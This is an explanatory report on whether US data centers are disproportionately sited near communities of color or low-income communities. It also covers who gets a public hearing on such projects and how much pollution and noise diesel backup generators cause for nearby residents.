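Hampton and Nost reach a similar result by a different method. Writing for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, which tracks federal environmental data, they used an archived EPA tool to find 550 data centers that the agency regulates. About 4 million people live within a mile of these sites. The surrounding neighborhoods had a disproportionately high share of people of color compared with the national median, but usually not of people with low incomes.

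The two researchers drew circles around the sites, while both national studies look only at the census tracts that contain data centers. Around hazardous waste sites, the racial disparity was much larger when measured with circles than with host tracts, so the national studies may understate the disparity around existing data centers. But the 550 sites are a small and unusual sample. All are subject to federal environmental rules, and facilities that aren't may be in different kinds of places.

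Hampton and Nost also found that levels of fine particles, NO2 and diesel particles in these neighborhoods were all above the national median. Among the neighborhoods near data centers, those with more people of color tended to have dirtier air, though the difference was smaller when the researchers ranked each neighborhood against others in its state. Low income had no clear link with pollution in the national rankings, but in the state rankings, lower-income neighborhoods tended to have more NO2 and diesel particles.

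These figures cover pollution from every source, including traffic and factories, and Hampton and Nost did not estimate how much comes from data centers. The figures therefore show only that data centers are often located where the air is already worse than average. New exhaust there adds to the pollution residents already breathe, even if the data center is a minor source.

### The largest sites follow a different pattern

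The November study separates hyperscale data centers from colocation facilities. Gault reports that companies typically do not build hyperscale sites in communities of color, and that most of the hyperscale sites that come with promises of large economic benefits are in white rural communities. The article's examples include Meta's $50 billion project in rural Louisiana. Small sites, such as colocation facilities, far outnumber hyperscale ones, so the overall odds ratios mostly describe the small sites.

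Both national studies look at whether a tract hosts a data center and ignore how large it is. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) identified 403 hyperscale sites that operated between May 2024 and April 2025 and estimated that they used at least 2.1% of US electricity. All US data centers used an estimated 4.7% in 2024, so these sites accounted for roughly 45% of data center electricity use, though they would make up only about 8% of a list of 5,291 data centers. A study that weighted each site by its electricity use could find a much smaller racial gap, or none.

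For noise and diesel exhaust, though, the number of people nearby matters at least as much as electricity use. Hampton and Nost's figures imply about 7,300 residents within a mile of each site. At the average density of the tracts with planned campuses, the same area would contain about 3,100, and probably fewer where the campus is in the emptier part of a large tract. A small colocation facility in a city may therefore disturb more households than a rural campus many times its size.

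Some hyperscale sites are exceptions to this pattern. The November study began after its researchers read about data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, polluting Black and brown communities, they told Gault. Those data centers belong to the AI company xAI and are among the largest in the country. The Memphis case is unusual for sites of that size, according to the study's results. It is still severe for the people who live there, and a national average does not measure how much pollution reaches them.

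A tract's average can also hide who lives right beside a site. In Taylor, Texas, a white family donated land to the city, intending it to become a park. The land borders a Black neighborhood and is now slated for a data center.

### State studies need a baseline

Narrower studies often report that many data centers are in vulnerable places. Readers can judge such a figure only if they know how many places overall meet the same definition of vulnerable.

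A September 2025 article by the Consumer Federation of America describes a national study that used the Environmental Justice Index, a federal score that combines pollution, health and social disadvantage for each census tract. The study found that data centers were not disproportionately located in high-scoring tracts. The article nevertheless reports a very strong correlation with social vulnerability, such as poverty and low education, because nearly half of the facilities were in tracts above the national median. Half of all tracts are above the median by definition, so these tracts have about their proportional share of data centers or slightly less. The figure does not support the article's claim that companies are targeting vulnerable communities, and it is more consistent with the income results of the May study.

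One of the figures from Washington State has a similar problem. The nonprofit Front and Centered placed 81 data centers on the state's map of environmental health disparities and found nearly half in tracts that score 7 or higher, according to Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State’s Data Centers*. The state sorts its tracts into ten groups of equal size, so about 40% of all tracts score that high. If companies had ignored the scores, about 32 of the 81 data centers would be in those tracts, compared with roughly 39 or 40 in the study. Chance could produce that difference, especially if several of the data centers share a tract.

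The racial result in Washington is more informative. More than half of the 81 data centers were in the tracts with the highest proportions of people of color. This is stronger evidence if "highest" means the top tenth of tracts than if it means, say, the top 40%. Front and Centered compiled its own list of data centers because the state has none. Its map is a simple overlay, without the kind of controls the November study used.

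Washington also shows that rural areas should not be assumed to be white. Companies have long built data centers in the central and eastern parts of the state, where federal dams supply cheap electricity. In Grant County, where 45% of the population is Hispanic, data centers use 37% of the energy. Many national figures on rural hosts obscure places like Grant County.

Studies that rely on an older census can miss people who have since moved near a data center site. In Georgia, one of the fastest-growing data center markets (John, 2026, *Mapping Data Center Development Using Urban’s Spatial Equity Data Tool*), Augusta officials authorized a $2 billion data center in 2022 on a 200-acre site, a ten-minute walk from a new housing development. Two-thirds of the people who have since moved into the development are Black, according to ABC News' *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents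 Having a Say* (2026), and the 2020 census could not have counted them there. Data centers and new housing often compete for the same land at the edge of growing cities, so this has probably happened elsewhere.

Tech Policy Press' *Data center boom risks health of already vulnerable communities* discusses Bayview-Hunters Point, a predominantly Black, Latino, Asian and Pacific Islander neighborhood in San Francisco. People who describe data centers as a new form of an old injustice often have neighborhoods like this in mind, but one neighborhood doesn't show how common such cases are.

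The Kapor Foundation, which advocates for racial equity in technology, sees a national trend of developers choosing vulnerable communities as "sacrifice zones", according to Center for Health Journalism's *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities*. But Dhanaraj Thakur, a coauthor of the November study, told Gault that he doubted developers were deliberately seeking out communities of color.

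### Where the planned campuses are

There is fairly good evidence that the neighborhoods around existing data centers are less white than average and no poorer. Two national studies and the smaller sample of regulated sites agree on race, and nothing in the state studies seriously contradicts them. Planned campuses will matter more because of their size. The May study's estimates imply total capacity of about 39 gigawatts in 2025 and 430 gigawatts in 2030 if developers build everything they have announced. Even if they build only a third of the additional capacity, about three-quarters of the 2030 total will be at sites that opened after 2025.

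Construction is shifting in the same direction as the announcements. *Data Center Development Is Booming in States That Voted For Trump* (Thomas, 2026) compares states by capacity instead of number of sites, using figures from the research company Cleanview. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, 56% of capacity was in states that Kamala Harris later won by at least five points. Now 60% of the capacity under construction is in states that Donald Trump won by that margin. Outside Virginia, 92% of the construction is in states that Trump won.

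The way a state votes does not reliably indicate who lives beside a data center, though. Augusta and Memphis are in states that Trump won. Thomas names Ellendale, North Dakota; Pecos, Texas; and Richland Parish, Louisiana, as typical of the remote places now receiving investment. Most Pecos residents are Hispanic.

The planned campuses also seem more concentrated. The May study's monthly average for 2010 to 2023 implies about 1,000 campuses in 728 tracts, or fewer than two per tract. The 3,900 planned campuses are in 705 tracts, or between five and six per tract. Some tracts will probably get one campus and others a dozen or more, but each tract counts once in the averages for race and income, so the table would not show whether the largest clusters are in unusually white or unusually poor places.

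Incomes in host tracts may fall as construction moves outward. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found that average income rises as density falls from city levels to about 500 people per square kilometer, roughly the density of a spacious suburb, and then falls at lower densities. As the average density of host tracts fell from 1,534 people per square kilometer to 610 and then to 383, their median income likewise rose and then fell. By 2029, host tracts are no richer than other tracts. If developers keep moving into emptier areas, the next host communities could be poorer than average, which would bring data centers closer to the older pattern for income but further from it for race.

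All of this assumes that completed projects will be in the same kinds of places as announced ones. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues consider that reasonable, but cancellations may not be random. According to a tool from Harvard researchers cited by ABC News, communities that received a public hearing were mostly white, and most projects that went to a hearing were blocked. If white communities stop more projects than others do, the completed campuses will be in less white places than the announced ones.

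Even a modest difference in completion rates between whiter and less white tracts would matter. Suppose half of the planned host tracts are 80% white and half are 40% white, which gives the 60% average in the May study. If developers complete every project in the less white half but only four-fifths of those in the whiter half, the average falls to about 58%, the same as in the rest of the country. If they complete only a third of the projects in the whiter half, it falls to 50%, the average for campuses that opened between 2010 and 2023.

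## Why are they built there, and who gets a hearing?

A developer chooses a site for a data center, and a local government then approves the project, refuses it, or finds that its rules already allow it. The result can be unequal even if neither considers race or income. Developers look for power lines and large pieces of land, and past decisions, some of them discriminatory, affected where these are and who lives beside them. Residents also can't fight a project unless they hear about it in time.

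### What developers look for

Access to electricity is usually the most important factor in choosing a data center site. Ma (2026) notes in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* that an AI campus often needs hundreds of megawatts within a short time, and that a nearby power line is not enough if the local substation has no spare capacity. Access to fiber-optic cables matters nearly as much. Developers also avoid areas prone to floods, earthquakes and storms, and they compare tax terms, permit times and the price of land with room to expand. Water matters more than it used to, but access to power often outweighs it.

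Eagle Rock Partners, a developer from Charlotte, North Carolina, chose two sites in 2025 that fit this description. According to Baxtel's *Pine Ridge Tech Park*, an industry directory entry, the company chose 291 acres in rural Twiggs County, Georgia, because two 230-kilovolt transmission lines already run nearby. The land is part of an 890-acre tract owned by the timber company Weyerhaeuser. In Colleton County, South Carolina, Eagle Rock chose about 850 acres of a 2,600-acre Weyerhaeuser tract, according to the Coastal Conservation League's *Defend the ACE Basin* (2025), a leaflet by opponents. When one company owns the whole tract, a developer can buy the site in a single purchase and has room to expand later.

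Tax terms can affect which state gets a project. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* reports that the company Switch lobbied for a Georgia tax exemption in 2018 and built a large campus 20 miles west of Atlanta right after the bill passed. But a statewide exemption cannot explain why a company picks one Georgia neighborhood over another.

### What the statistical studies find

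*Urban infrastructure and fossil fuel industrial legacy drive US data center siting*, a 2026 paper in *Nature Cities*, uses ten characteristics of 910 metropolitan and micropolitan areas to predict how many data centers each area has. This is the study of 4,283 data centers that NYU Tandon announced. The table shows how the expected number changes when one characteristic is one standard deviation higher and the others stay the same.

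| Characteristic | Expected number of data centers |
|---|---|
| Generating capacity | 3.8 times as many |
| Technology jobs, relative to population | 2.1 times as many |
| Broadband quality | 1.6 times as many |
| Retired coal plants | 18% more |
| Energy spending | 14% more |
| State tax incentives | 13% more |
| Natural hazards | 38% fewer |
| Water stress, grid stress, swings in electricity prices | No clear difference |

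Models of this kind normally work with the logarithm of the expected number, so the coefficient of 1.324 for generating capacity means multiplying the expected number of data centers by e^1.324, or about 3.8. The order of the characteristics is more trustworthy than the sizes of their effects. The figure of 3.8 probably overstates the importance of power, because large metropolitan areas have more customers for data centers as well as more power plants, and the ten characteristics do not include population. The same multiplier also cannot hold for the largest areas, since it would mean that Houston's generating capacity multiplies its expected number of data centers by nearly two million.

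Power plants may also follow data centers. Ma found that US counties added more generating capacity as their data centers grew between 2010 and 2024, with no clear increase before the first data center arrived. The size of this effect is very uncertain. Ma's main estimate is about 3 MW of new capacity for every 2.7-fold increase in data center floor area. Another estimate shows an increase of about 1,600 MW three years after a county's first data center, but its confidence interval runs from a drop of 282 MW to a rise of 3,522 MW. In the Northeast, the relationship was negative.

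Ma argues that this timing effectively rules out plentiful power as the main reason for choosing a county, but the evidence is not strong enough to show that. Ma's main comparison covers newly added capacity and excludes lasting differences between counties, such as how many power plants they already had. Developers could prefer counties with plenty of power and still lead utilities to build more there. If so, people who live near power plants today are more likely than others to get data centers nearby, and then more power plants.

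Neither study examines who lives next to the sites, which is a serious gap because data centers cluster within metropolitan areas. The *Nature Cities* study grouped the sites in 148 areas into clusters. On average, sites were less than 3 kilometers from the center of their cluster, and the clusters in an area were about 27 kilometers apart. One part of a metropolitan area may therefore have many data centers while most of it has none, so figures for the whole area are a poor guide to who lives in that part.

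### How neutral criteria can produce unequal results

Power, fiber and technology jobs draw data centers to large metropolitan areas, many of them prosperous. That could explain why neighborhoods with existing data centers are less white than average but no poorer. But new campuses need hundreds of acres, which pushes them toward the countryside, where the population is usually whiter. In parts of the rural South, though, the people living beside a large timber tract may be Black.

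A retired coal plant leaves behind a grid connection and industrial land that a data center can use. If a utility built the plant near people with little political influence, a data center that reuses the connection will have the same neighbors. The *Nature Cities* results suggest that this happens, but not often enough to explain much of the national pattern.

Developers who want to build quickly can favor places with less oversight. In *The AI Data Center Boom, Redlining's Long Shadow*, Paudel writes that the developers of a $10 billion project in Imperial County, California, chose land outside any city to avoid a lengthy state environmental review. The county approved the project despite protests so loud that officials had to pause a meeting, and the City of Imperial sued. Poor counties with few planners and an urgent need for revenue may approve projects fastest, which would lead developers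 in a hurry to low-income areas.

Paudel, who works at the Greenlining Institute, an advocacy group, traces the pattern to redlining. Lenders once refused mortgages and other credit in Black and brown neighborhoods, and she argues that decades of this practice concentrated poverty and pollution there. She says data centers now go mostly to distressed communities, where land is cheaper and resistance has been weaker. She offers no measurements of her own, and the national figures do not support her claim about distress, since tracts with data centers have higher incomes than other tracts.

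A narrower version of the argument is more plausible. Data center companies that want industrial land may be following old racial zoning, like Birmingham's, without looking at who lives nearby. The November 2026 national study still found the racial gap after adjusting for land cost and distance to major transmission lines, so those two criteria do not fully explain it. The study does not list industrial zoning among its controls. A good test would be whether industrial parcels in formerly redlined areas are more likely to get a data center than other industrial parcels in the same city.

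### Who gets a hearing

Zoning also affects whether residents have a say. The National League of Cities (2025) distinguishes between projects that a developer can build "by right" and those that need a conditional use permit or a special exception. If the zoning code already allows data centers on a site, planning staff check the plans against the code, usually without a hearing. Conditional use permits and special exceptions require a decision by a board or council, normally after a hearing. People who live beside industrial land may therefore be the most likely to have a data center built nearby and the least likely to get a hearing about it. Chandler, Arizona, now requires a public hearing for every new data center.

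Researchers at Harvard built a tool called Zoned Out to track which communities get a hearing before a data center is built. ABC News reports that communities with a hearing were nearly 80% white on average, while in those without one, roughly 60% of residents were people of color. The white share differs by about 40 percentage points, five times the gap between tracts with existing data centers and other tracts. Either access to hearings is far more unequal than siting, or the tool covers an unusual set of projects.

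Communities blocked 66% of the projects that had a hearing, while 80% of those without one won approval. Aino Halonen, a former AI worker who led the research, calls the result "systemic injustice".

The figures on outcomes do not prove that hearings stop data centers. Officials may be more likely to hold a hearing when residents are already angry. The law also tends to require hearings for requests that a board is free to refuse. A project that the code allows by right is hard to refuse, with or without a hearing.

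Differences in local opposition could explain the gap in failure rates even if hearings had no effect. Suppose projects fail 80% of the time when residents organize against them and 10% of the time when they do not. If residents organized against 80% of the projects with hearings, 66% of all projects with hearings would fail (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10%). If they organized against one in seven of the projects without hearings, 20% of all projects without hearings would fail. These rates match the Zoned Out figures, assuming that every project without approval failed.

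Residents often learn about a project from the notice of a hearing, so part of the effect of organizing is due to the hearing itself. Researchers could help separate the two effects by comparing similar projects in Chandler before and after the city's rule changed. Selection also doesn't explain the racial gap in access to hearings. Even if white communities get more hearings because they are better at demanding them, the residents of other communities still had no chance to speak.

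Getting a hearing does not give residents the power to stop a project. In Twiggs County, commissioners approved Eagle Rock's campus in September 2025 after a meeting that lasted more than two hours and overflowed into the hallway. Residents booed the decision, according to The Macon Melody's *Despite outcry, Twiggs skips review, approves data center*. The developer had held question-and-answer sessions the day before and promised 600 jobs. Residents sued, and News From The States' *Data center gold rush* reports their claim that the county had posted the public notice in the wrong place. In Bessemer, Alabama, near Birmingham, dozens of residents came to a meeting and all opposed a large data center. Zoning commissioners still voted to recommend allowing data centers on light industrial land, according to Inside Climate News' *An Alabama City Recommends Changing Its Laws*.

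*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a report for the consultancy Carbon Direct, covers 46 AI data center projects that failed or stalled because of local opposition between January 2024 and May 2026. The surrounding communities were slightly whiter than the country as a whole and had modestly higher incomes. The sample included almost no poorer communities with more residents of color.

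The tracts with planned campuses are slightly whiter and better off than average, so if every planned project were equally likely to fail, the failed ones would on average look a lot like Gutierrez's 46. The resemblance means that the 46 don't by themselves show that white communities win these fights and others lose. The near absence of poorer, less white communities is stronger evidence, but it could mean either that residents there lost more often or that they faced fewer large proposals. Gutierrez has no matching list of projects that went ahead.

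### Colleton County, South Carolina

A week after winning approval in Twiggs County, Eagle Rock applied to rezone 634 acres in Jones County, Georgia, for another campus (41NBC's *Opposition to proposed Jones County data center continues to grow*). Jones County had just adopted rules on where data centers could go and how much noise they could make. The county administrator, Jason Rizner, said the rules would give everybody "some clarity" and pointed to a 950-acre industrial park with utilities already in place. Residents organized against the project. On October 20, 2025, the day of a planning commission meeting, the county confirmed that Eagle Rock had withdrawn its application (41NBC's *Jones County Commissioners approve new zoning ordinance* (2025)).

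The following month, the Colleton County Council created a special exception that allowed data centers in rural areas. Eagle Rock then applied to put nine buildings on 859 acres near Green Pond, in the ACE Basin, one of the largest undeveloped areas on the East Coast. According to a commentary by an opponent, *Who will pay to run the Colleton County data center?* (Teague, 2025), the developer estimated the campus's demand at 1,000 MW. Under the new ordinance, the project needed only one vote by the county's zoning appeals board.

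Mahoney reports in *After a white town rejected a data center* that five churches, most of them Black, spread word of a meeting on December 16. Many of those who came had learned of the plan only about a week earlier. One pastor, whose church is within sight of the land, had heard nothing until an environmental activist called him. Residents worried about their private wells, noise, home values and family cemeteries.

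Two days later, hundreds of people came to a public session in Walterboro. Because of the outcry, the zoning board had decided to take comments without voting. Ken Loeber, Eagle Rock's cofounder, acknowledged that residents had "real viable concerns". According to *ACE Basin Data Center Draws Ire at Zoning Appeals Meeting* (Nolan, 2025), he said that a closed cooling system would save water but use more electricity, that no buildings would stand on wetlands, and that the company would pay for the grid upgrades the site required. He also promised about 450 jobs. Chip Campsen, the area's state senator, warned of the risk to the Ashepoo River. Richard Burke, whose parents live about a quarter mile from the site, argued that industry there was not part of the county's own plan. Sheriff's deputies escorted Loeber out for his safety.

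In January 2026, the council replaced the zoning board's chairman, Sam Bethay, when his term expired. Nolan's *ACE Basin Data Center Drama* reports that Bethay had postponed the vote and that unnamed sources expected his successor to be friendlier to the project. Two residents sued the same month, arguing that the special exception violated state law and the county's plan, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Landowners sue Colleton County over data center ordinance* (2026).

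In October, the county settled and agreed to ban data centers across most of its part of the ACE Basin, including the proposed site (Mahoney, *Residents Stopped a Data Center*, 2026). Edward Moultrie, the pastor of a nearby church, called the settlement "a relief". But in September, the council had approved zoning changes to allow data centers farther north in the county (WTMA, *Colleton County leaders OK zoning changes to allow data centers farther north*, 2026). The settlement also does not stop two utilities' plan to build a gas-fired power plant on the Edisto River.

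Mahoney presents Colleton as a project that moved to an area with a larger Black share of the population after mostly white Jones County, Georgia, rejected it. Colleton's Black population share is nearly twice that of Jones County, and the sequence of events fits this account. But Jones County never voted on the application. Eagle Rock had also succeeded in Twiggs County before it tried Jones County, and the same timber company owns the Twiggs and Colleton sites. Three applications by one developer cannot show whether it was looking for weaker opposition, large tracts of timberland, or both.

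The residents of Colleton also had allies that many communities lack. Conservation groups, politicians of both parties and thousands of other people wanted to protect the ACE Basin itself, and the settlement follows the basin's boundaries. A Black neighborhood beside an ordinary industrial parcel could have the same objections but a much weaker coalition.

### Augusta, Georgia

Zakiya Mabery lives in Hayne's Station, a new housing development near Augusta's $2 billion data center. She learned of the project, called Project Eisenhower, only after officials had authorized it in 2022 without a public hearing. She had bought her house just months before, and told the news outlet Capital B, in a story carried by ABC News, that she would not have bought it if she had known about the plan. Construction began in 2026, and residents have since taken their complaints to the city's planning commission.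 Another resident, Charles Zabel, said they still hadn't had "a meaningful voice".

The lack of a hearing does not show that officials wanted to keep Black residents out of the decision. The zoning may already have allowed the project, and people were only beginning to move into Hayne's Station. A hearing in 2022 could have included Mabery, but not the people who moved in later, two-thirds of whom are Black. They would have needed a warning before they bought their homes. When construction comes four years after authorization, the people who live beside a data center may not be the ones who could have spoken at its hearing.

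### Putting it to a vote

Seven in ten Americans oppose building data centers in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited in 2026 by the city of Spokane, Washington. Some local governments have responded with temporary bans. *AI data center fights spread from counties to campaign trail* (OToole, 2026) reports that 13 South Carolina counties adopted one between January and September 2026, six of them in September.

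In November 2026, more than 40 jurisdictions let voters decide on data centers directly. Voters sided against the industry in nearly every case, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). ABC News reports that these jurisdictions were on average more than 83% white and less than 5% Black.

The places that voted were therefore much whiter than the tracts with planned campuses, which are 60% white on average. Part of the difference probably comes from geography. The measures were held in only ten states, often in small towns, and not every state allows a local vote. Many of the largest projects are also going to white rural communities, whose residents have good reason to demand a vote. But residents of Augusta and Colleton County also objected strongly, and they had to rely on public meetings or, in Colleton, a lawsuit.

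## What reaches the nearest neighbors from backup generators and cooling equipment?

Each backup generator at a data center runs for only a few hours in an ordinary year, so neighbors face greater danger from a long outage or a grid emergency that keeps dozens of generators running for days. The cooling fans run all the time, usually at noise levels that local rules allow.

### Why a campus keeps so many generators

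Data centers serve banks, hospitals and other customers that expect no downtime, so operators install enough generators to run the whole site through an outage of several days. Each generator typically produces one to three megawatts. A campus that draws 500 MW would need 200 generators of 2.5 MW, plus spares. *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (Eslami, 2025) reports that even a 30 MW site in Texas often has 10 to 15 generators.

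JLARC counted about 8,000 permitted generators at Virginia data centers in 2024, an average of 54 per site. By the end of 2025 the state had more than 10,500, with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*. A site can store enough fuel to last up to 96 hours, and that fuel can leak. In Secaucus, New Jersey, about 5,000 gallons of diesel leaked from a data center's tank into a creek, according to the environmental activist Erin Brockovich.

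Virginia operators told JLARC that they usually run each generator for 10 to 30 minutes a month and for one to four hours once a year. That comes to 3 to 10 hours a year, somewhat less than the 10 to 20 hours that Han and colleagues report. Eslami gives 50 to 150 hours for Texas. Most of the Virginia operators had no more than two outages per site in two years, and nearly all of those outages lasted one to five hours.

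Operators stagger the tests, which keeps the exhaust at any one moment low but spreads it over many days. A site that tested each of its 54 generators separately once a month would run 648 tests a year, or nearly two a day. Discovery Elementary School in Ashburn, Virginia, is within half a mile of 11 data centers with as many as 264 generators, according to All Virginia News' *Report raises air-quality questions for Ashburn school ringed by 11 data centers* (2026). Testing 264 generators in the same way would mean almost nine tests a day near the school.

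### Tier 2 and Tier 4 engines

The EPA sorts diesel engines into tiers by how much they emit. Most Virginia data centers use Tier 2 engines, which generally have no equipment to clean the exhaust. Tier 4 engines have this equipment. Operators can also fit a Tier 2 engine with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to remove most of the NOx. JLARC reports that either option can cut NOx and particles by up to 90% over long runs. The catalyst has to heat up before it works well, so the benefit is smaller in a ten-minute test than in a long outage.

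Pennsylvania's environmental regulator notes that Tier 2 engines are cheaper and easier to obtain than Tier 4 engines and are subject to less monitoring (Pennsylvania DEP, 2025). It finds Tier 4 engines mostly at larger or newer data centers. In 2024, JLARC found only one site in Virginia that used them.

Cleaner backup generators don't necessarily reduce pollution, because Virginia lets them run for more hours. The state allows Tier 2 engines to run only in emergencies and for maintenance, but doesn't restrict the cleaner Tier 4 engines this way. News From The States reports that large operators have begun adding Tier 4 engines. An engine that emits a tenth as much per hour but runs for 150 hours instead of 15 produces the same total pollution.

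In April 2026, Virginia lawmakers required new and expanding data centers to meet the strictest standards for diesel generators, starting on July 1. Developers, including Amazon and Google, filed 19 applications in time to use the older standards, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers raced to beat Virginia’s new clean air law*.

### What Northern Virginia's generators emit

Virginia's permits cap the yearly emissions of each data center site. Han and colleagues added up the limits in permits issued through the end of 2024 and got about 13,000 US tons of NOx and 600 tons of PM2.5. In 2023, the industry emitted about 7% of what its permits allowed, mostly during tests. At that rate, the sites permitted through 2024 would emit about 900 tons of NOx a year.

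JLARC concluded that data centers produce less than 4% of Northern Virginia's NOx. Researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) mapped emissions from 138 data centers in the region and put the share at 11%, according to VCU News' *Northern Virginia data center air pollution rivals power plant emissions*. The two figures are compatible because VCU's covers only stationary sources such as power plants, not cars and trucks. The data centers' NOx emissions more than doubled between 2015 and 2023.

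If every data center in Northern Virginia reached its NOx limit, together they would emit more than 9,000 tons, about half of what all sources in the region now emit in a year. JLARC expects that a data center could reach its limit within a few days of running its generators continuously.

Something close to this happened at a Microsoft data center in Leesburg in June 2025. After a substation failed, the site ran 62 diesel generators for a week and exceeded its permit limits for both fuel and emissions. Virginia fined Microsoft $2.4 million. According to Brockovich's summary of the state's order, Microsoft disputed the emissions calculations, but new measurements from the exhaust stacks still showed violations. A week is 168 hours, which equals about 11 years of tests at 15 hours a year.

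These totals are of little use for judging the air at a particular house or school. According to JLARC, the region's air monitors are too far apart to detect local effects. In 2026, the state began measuring PM2.5, NO2 and carbon monoxide near data centers in Loudoun and Prince William counties. The goal, according to Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Monitoring Project*, is to find out whether those areas need more monitoring.

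The federal standard for short-term NO2 could also miss brief episodes. It sets a limit of 100 parts per billion for the 98th percentile of each year's daily highest hourly readings, averaged over three years. About seven days a year can therefore exceed 100 parts per billion without a violation. An outage lasting less than a week could fit within that allowance, no matter how high the readings were nearby.

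### The estimate of deaths and health costs

Han and colleagues estimate that Virginia's backup generators cause 13 to 19 deaths, about 14,000 cases of asthma symptoms, and $220 million to $300 million in health costs a year. They assume that the generators emit 10% of what their permits allow, slightly more than the 7% they emitted in 2023.

The researchers used COBRA, an EPA screening model that gives quick, approximate answers. It takes the tons of pollution released in each county and uses a table of coefficients to estimate how much they raise levels of fine particles (PM2.5) and ozone in every other county. It then applies results from health studies to estimate deaths and illnesses. The results for deaths imply that one extra microgram of PM2.5 per cubic meter of air raises the death rate by about 0.6% to 1.1%. Finally, it assigns a dollar value to each death or illness.

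For changes this small, the results are nearly proportional to emissions, so readers can rescale them for a different emissions assumption. The table shows the rescaled results for the 2023 level and for the full limits.

| Share of permitted emissions | Deaths a year | Health costs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (the 2023 level) | 9–13 | $150–210 million |
| 10% (the main estimate) | 13–19 | $220–300 million |
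| 100% (every site at its limit) | 130–190 | $2.2–3.0 billion |

The last row is the least reliable because the model is built around yearly averages, while a long regional outage would release most of a year's permitted pollution within days. The harm would depend on the weather on those days.

beSpacific's *As data centers boom, Virginians breathe the exhaust of 10,000 diesel generators* reports a lower estimate from researchers at VCU and the University of Washington, working for The Washington Post, who found that the generators cause at least three premature deaths a year. That figure is a minimum and relies partly on reported emissions, so it does not rule out the higher estimate. The real number could be anywhere from a few deaths a year to about 20.

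### Who breathes the exhaust

In the COBRA results, Fairfax City has the highest cost per household, at about $100 a year, followed by Falls Church at $58 and Montgomery County, Maryland, at $47. Loudoun County, which has the most data centers, is tenth at $30. Its residents bear about 2% of the total cost, because fine particles and ozone spread over a region with millions of people.

Fairfax City and Montgomery County are richer and less white than the country as a whole. Median household income is well above $100,000 in both, compared with roughly $80,000 nationally. About 40% of Montgomery County's residents and about half of Fairfax City's are non-Hispanic white, compared with 58% of Americans. Nationally, neighborhoods with existing data centers are also richer and less white.

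The ranking is less precise than it looks. Fairfax City lies inside Fairfax County, where the cost is only $36 per household. The air is unlikely to change that much at the city line, so part of the gap probably arises because COBRA produces one result for each county or independent city. COBRA also includes only the harm from particles and ozone, not the direct effects of NO2. Those effects matter most close to the engines, so the model probably understates the burden on the nearest neighbors.

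*Localized Air Pollution Impacts from Data Centers in Northern Virginia* (Pitt, Suen and Plisko, 2026), the VCU study, looks at neighborhoods instead of counties and finds a different pattern. Exposure to generator emissions tended to be higher in areas with lower incomes, less education and more renters, but it was not linked to race. In some neighborhoods near clusters of data centers, exposure already matches or exceeds that from the Possum Point power station.

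Both results can be true because Northern Virginia is one of the richest regions in the country, and a neighborhood that is poor for the region may have an average income for the country. Generator exhaust can therefore fall mainly on a wealthy region and, within it, more heavily on lower-income residents.

### Running generators to support the grid

In 2025, the EPA clarified that data centers may run backup generators for up to 50 hours a year to support the grid outside emergencies, if they meet certain conditions and their air permits allow it. A generator that now runs 15 hours a year for tests could run 65. Virginia's permits do not allow this for Tier 2 engines, which JLARC says should not be used this way because of their emissions.

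Emergency orders can go further. In December 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright complained that 35 gigawatts of backup generators were "just sitting there" (Wittenberg, *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, 2026). In January 2026, during Winter Storm Fern, his department authorized grid operators in Texas, the Carolinas and the Mid-Atlantic to call on generators at data centers. PJM, the Mid-Atlantic operator, could use them only as a last resort, and its authority to do so ended on February 2 after one extension (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026).

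PJM said at the time that it did not expect to need the generators, Utility Dive reported. If it had used them, neighbors would have lost much of their usual protection. Emissions and running hours under the orders do not count toward permit limits, according to PJM's *MC Legal Report* (2026). State officials also said regulators would not necessarily know when generators in Virginia started up, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*.

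A blackout in freezing weather can also kill people, so a few hours of diesel exhaust may be the lesser harm. This argument for the orders is weaker if they become routine. *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups* (Kenney, 2026) reports that the department again let data centers switch to backup power in July 2026, this time during a heat wave. NOx forms more ozone in summer, so the same exhaust can do more damage in July than in January.

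### Washington, Texas and California

Quincy, Washington, is a small farming town where most residents are Hispanic and several companies run data centers. Han and colleagues report that generators at some of these sites emitted 3% to 12% of what their permits allowed. This range is similar to Virginia's, so the 10% assumption looks reasonable. But individual sites can be far above the average, and some in Northern Virginia already emit 30% or more of their limits.

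Eslami estimates that testing at one large data center in Texas emits about 12 metric tons of NOx a year, and that a single 2.5 MW generator emits more than 5 tons in 100 hours. Ten such generators would emit 12 tons if each ran for about 24 hours, so the site total is more consistent with Virginia's test schedules than with the 50 to 150 hours Eslami gives for Texas.

Texas lets many backup generators operate under a standard permit, without a detailed model of where the exhaust will go. Regulators may therefore never add up the pollution from several data centers in the same business district. In Houston, many data centers are beside communities that already have heavy industrial pollution. Eslami adds that Texas operators often test their generators in summer, when ozone forms most easily. Moving those tests to cooler months would cost little.

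Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, has a large cluster of data centers. A UC Riverside report (2025) recommends that California encourage data centers to replace diesel generators with cleaner equipment such as long-duration batteries. Its health estimates cover the whole state, so they can't show how much exhaust reaches Santa Clara neighborhoods.

### Noise

Diesel generators can reach 105 decibels, according to EESI's *Data centers are hotbeds of health risks*. If that is the level one meter away, the sound would fall to about 65 decibels at 100 meters in the open, and ten generators running together would produce about 75 decibels at that distance. A resident of Sterling, Virginia, said in July 2026 that noise and fumes from a data center's generators had forced him to leave his home (Williams, 2026, *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*).

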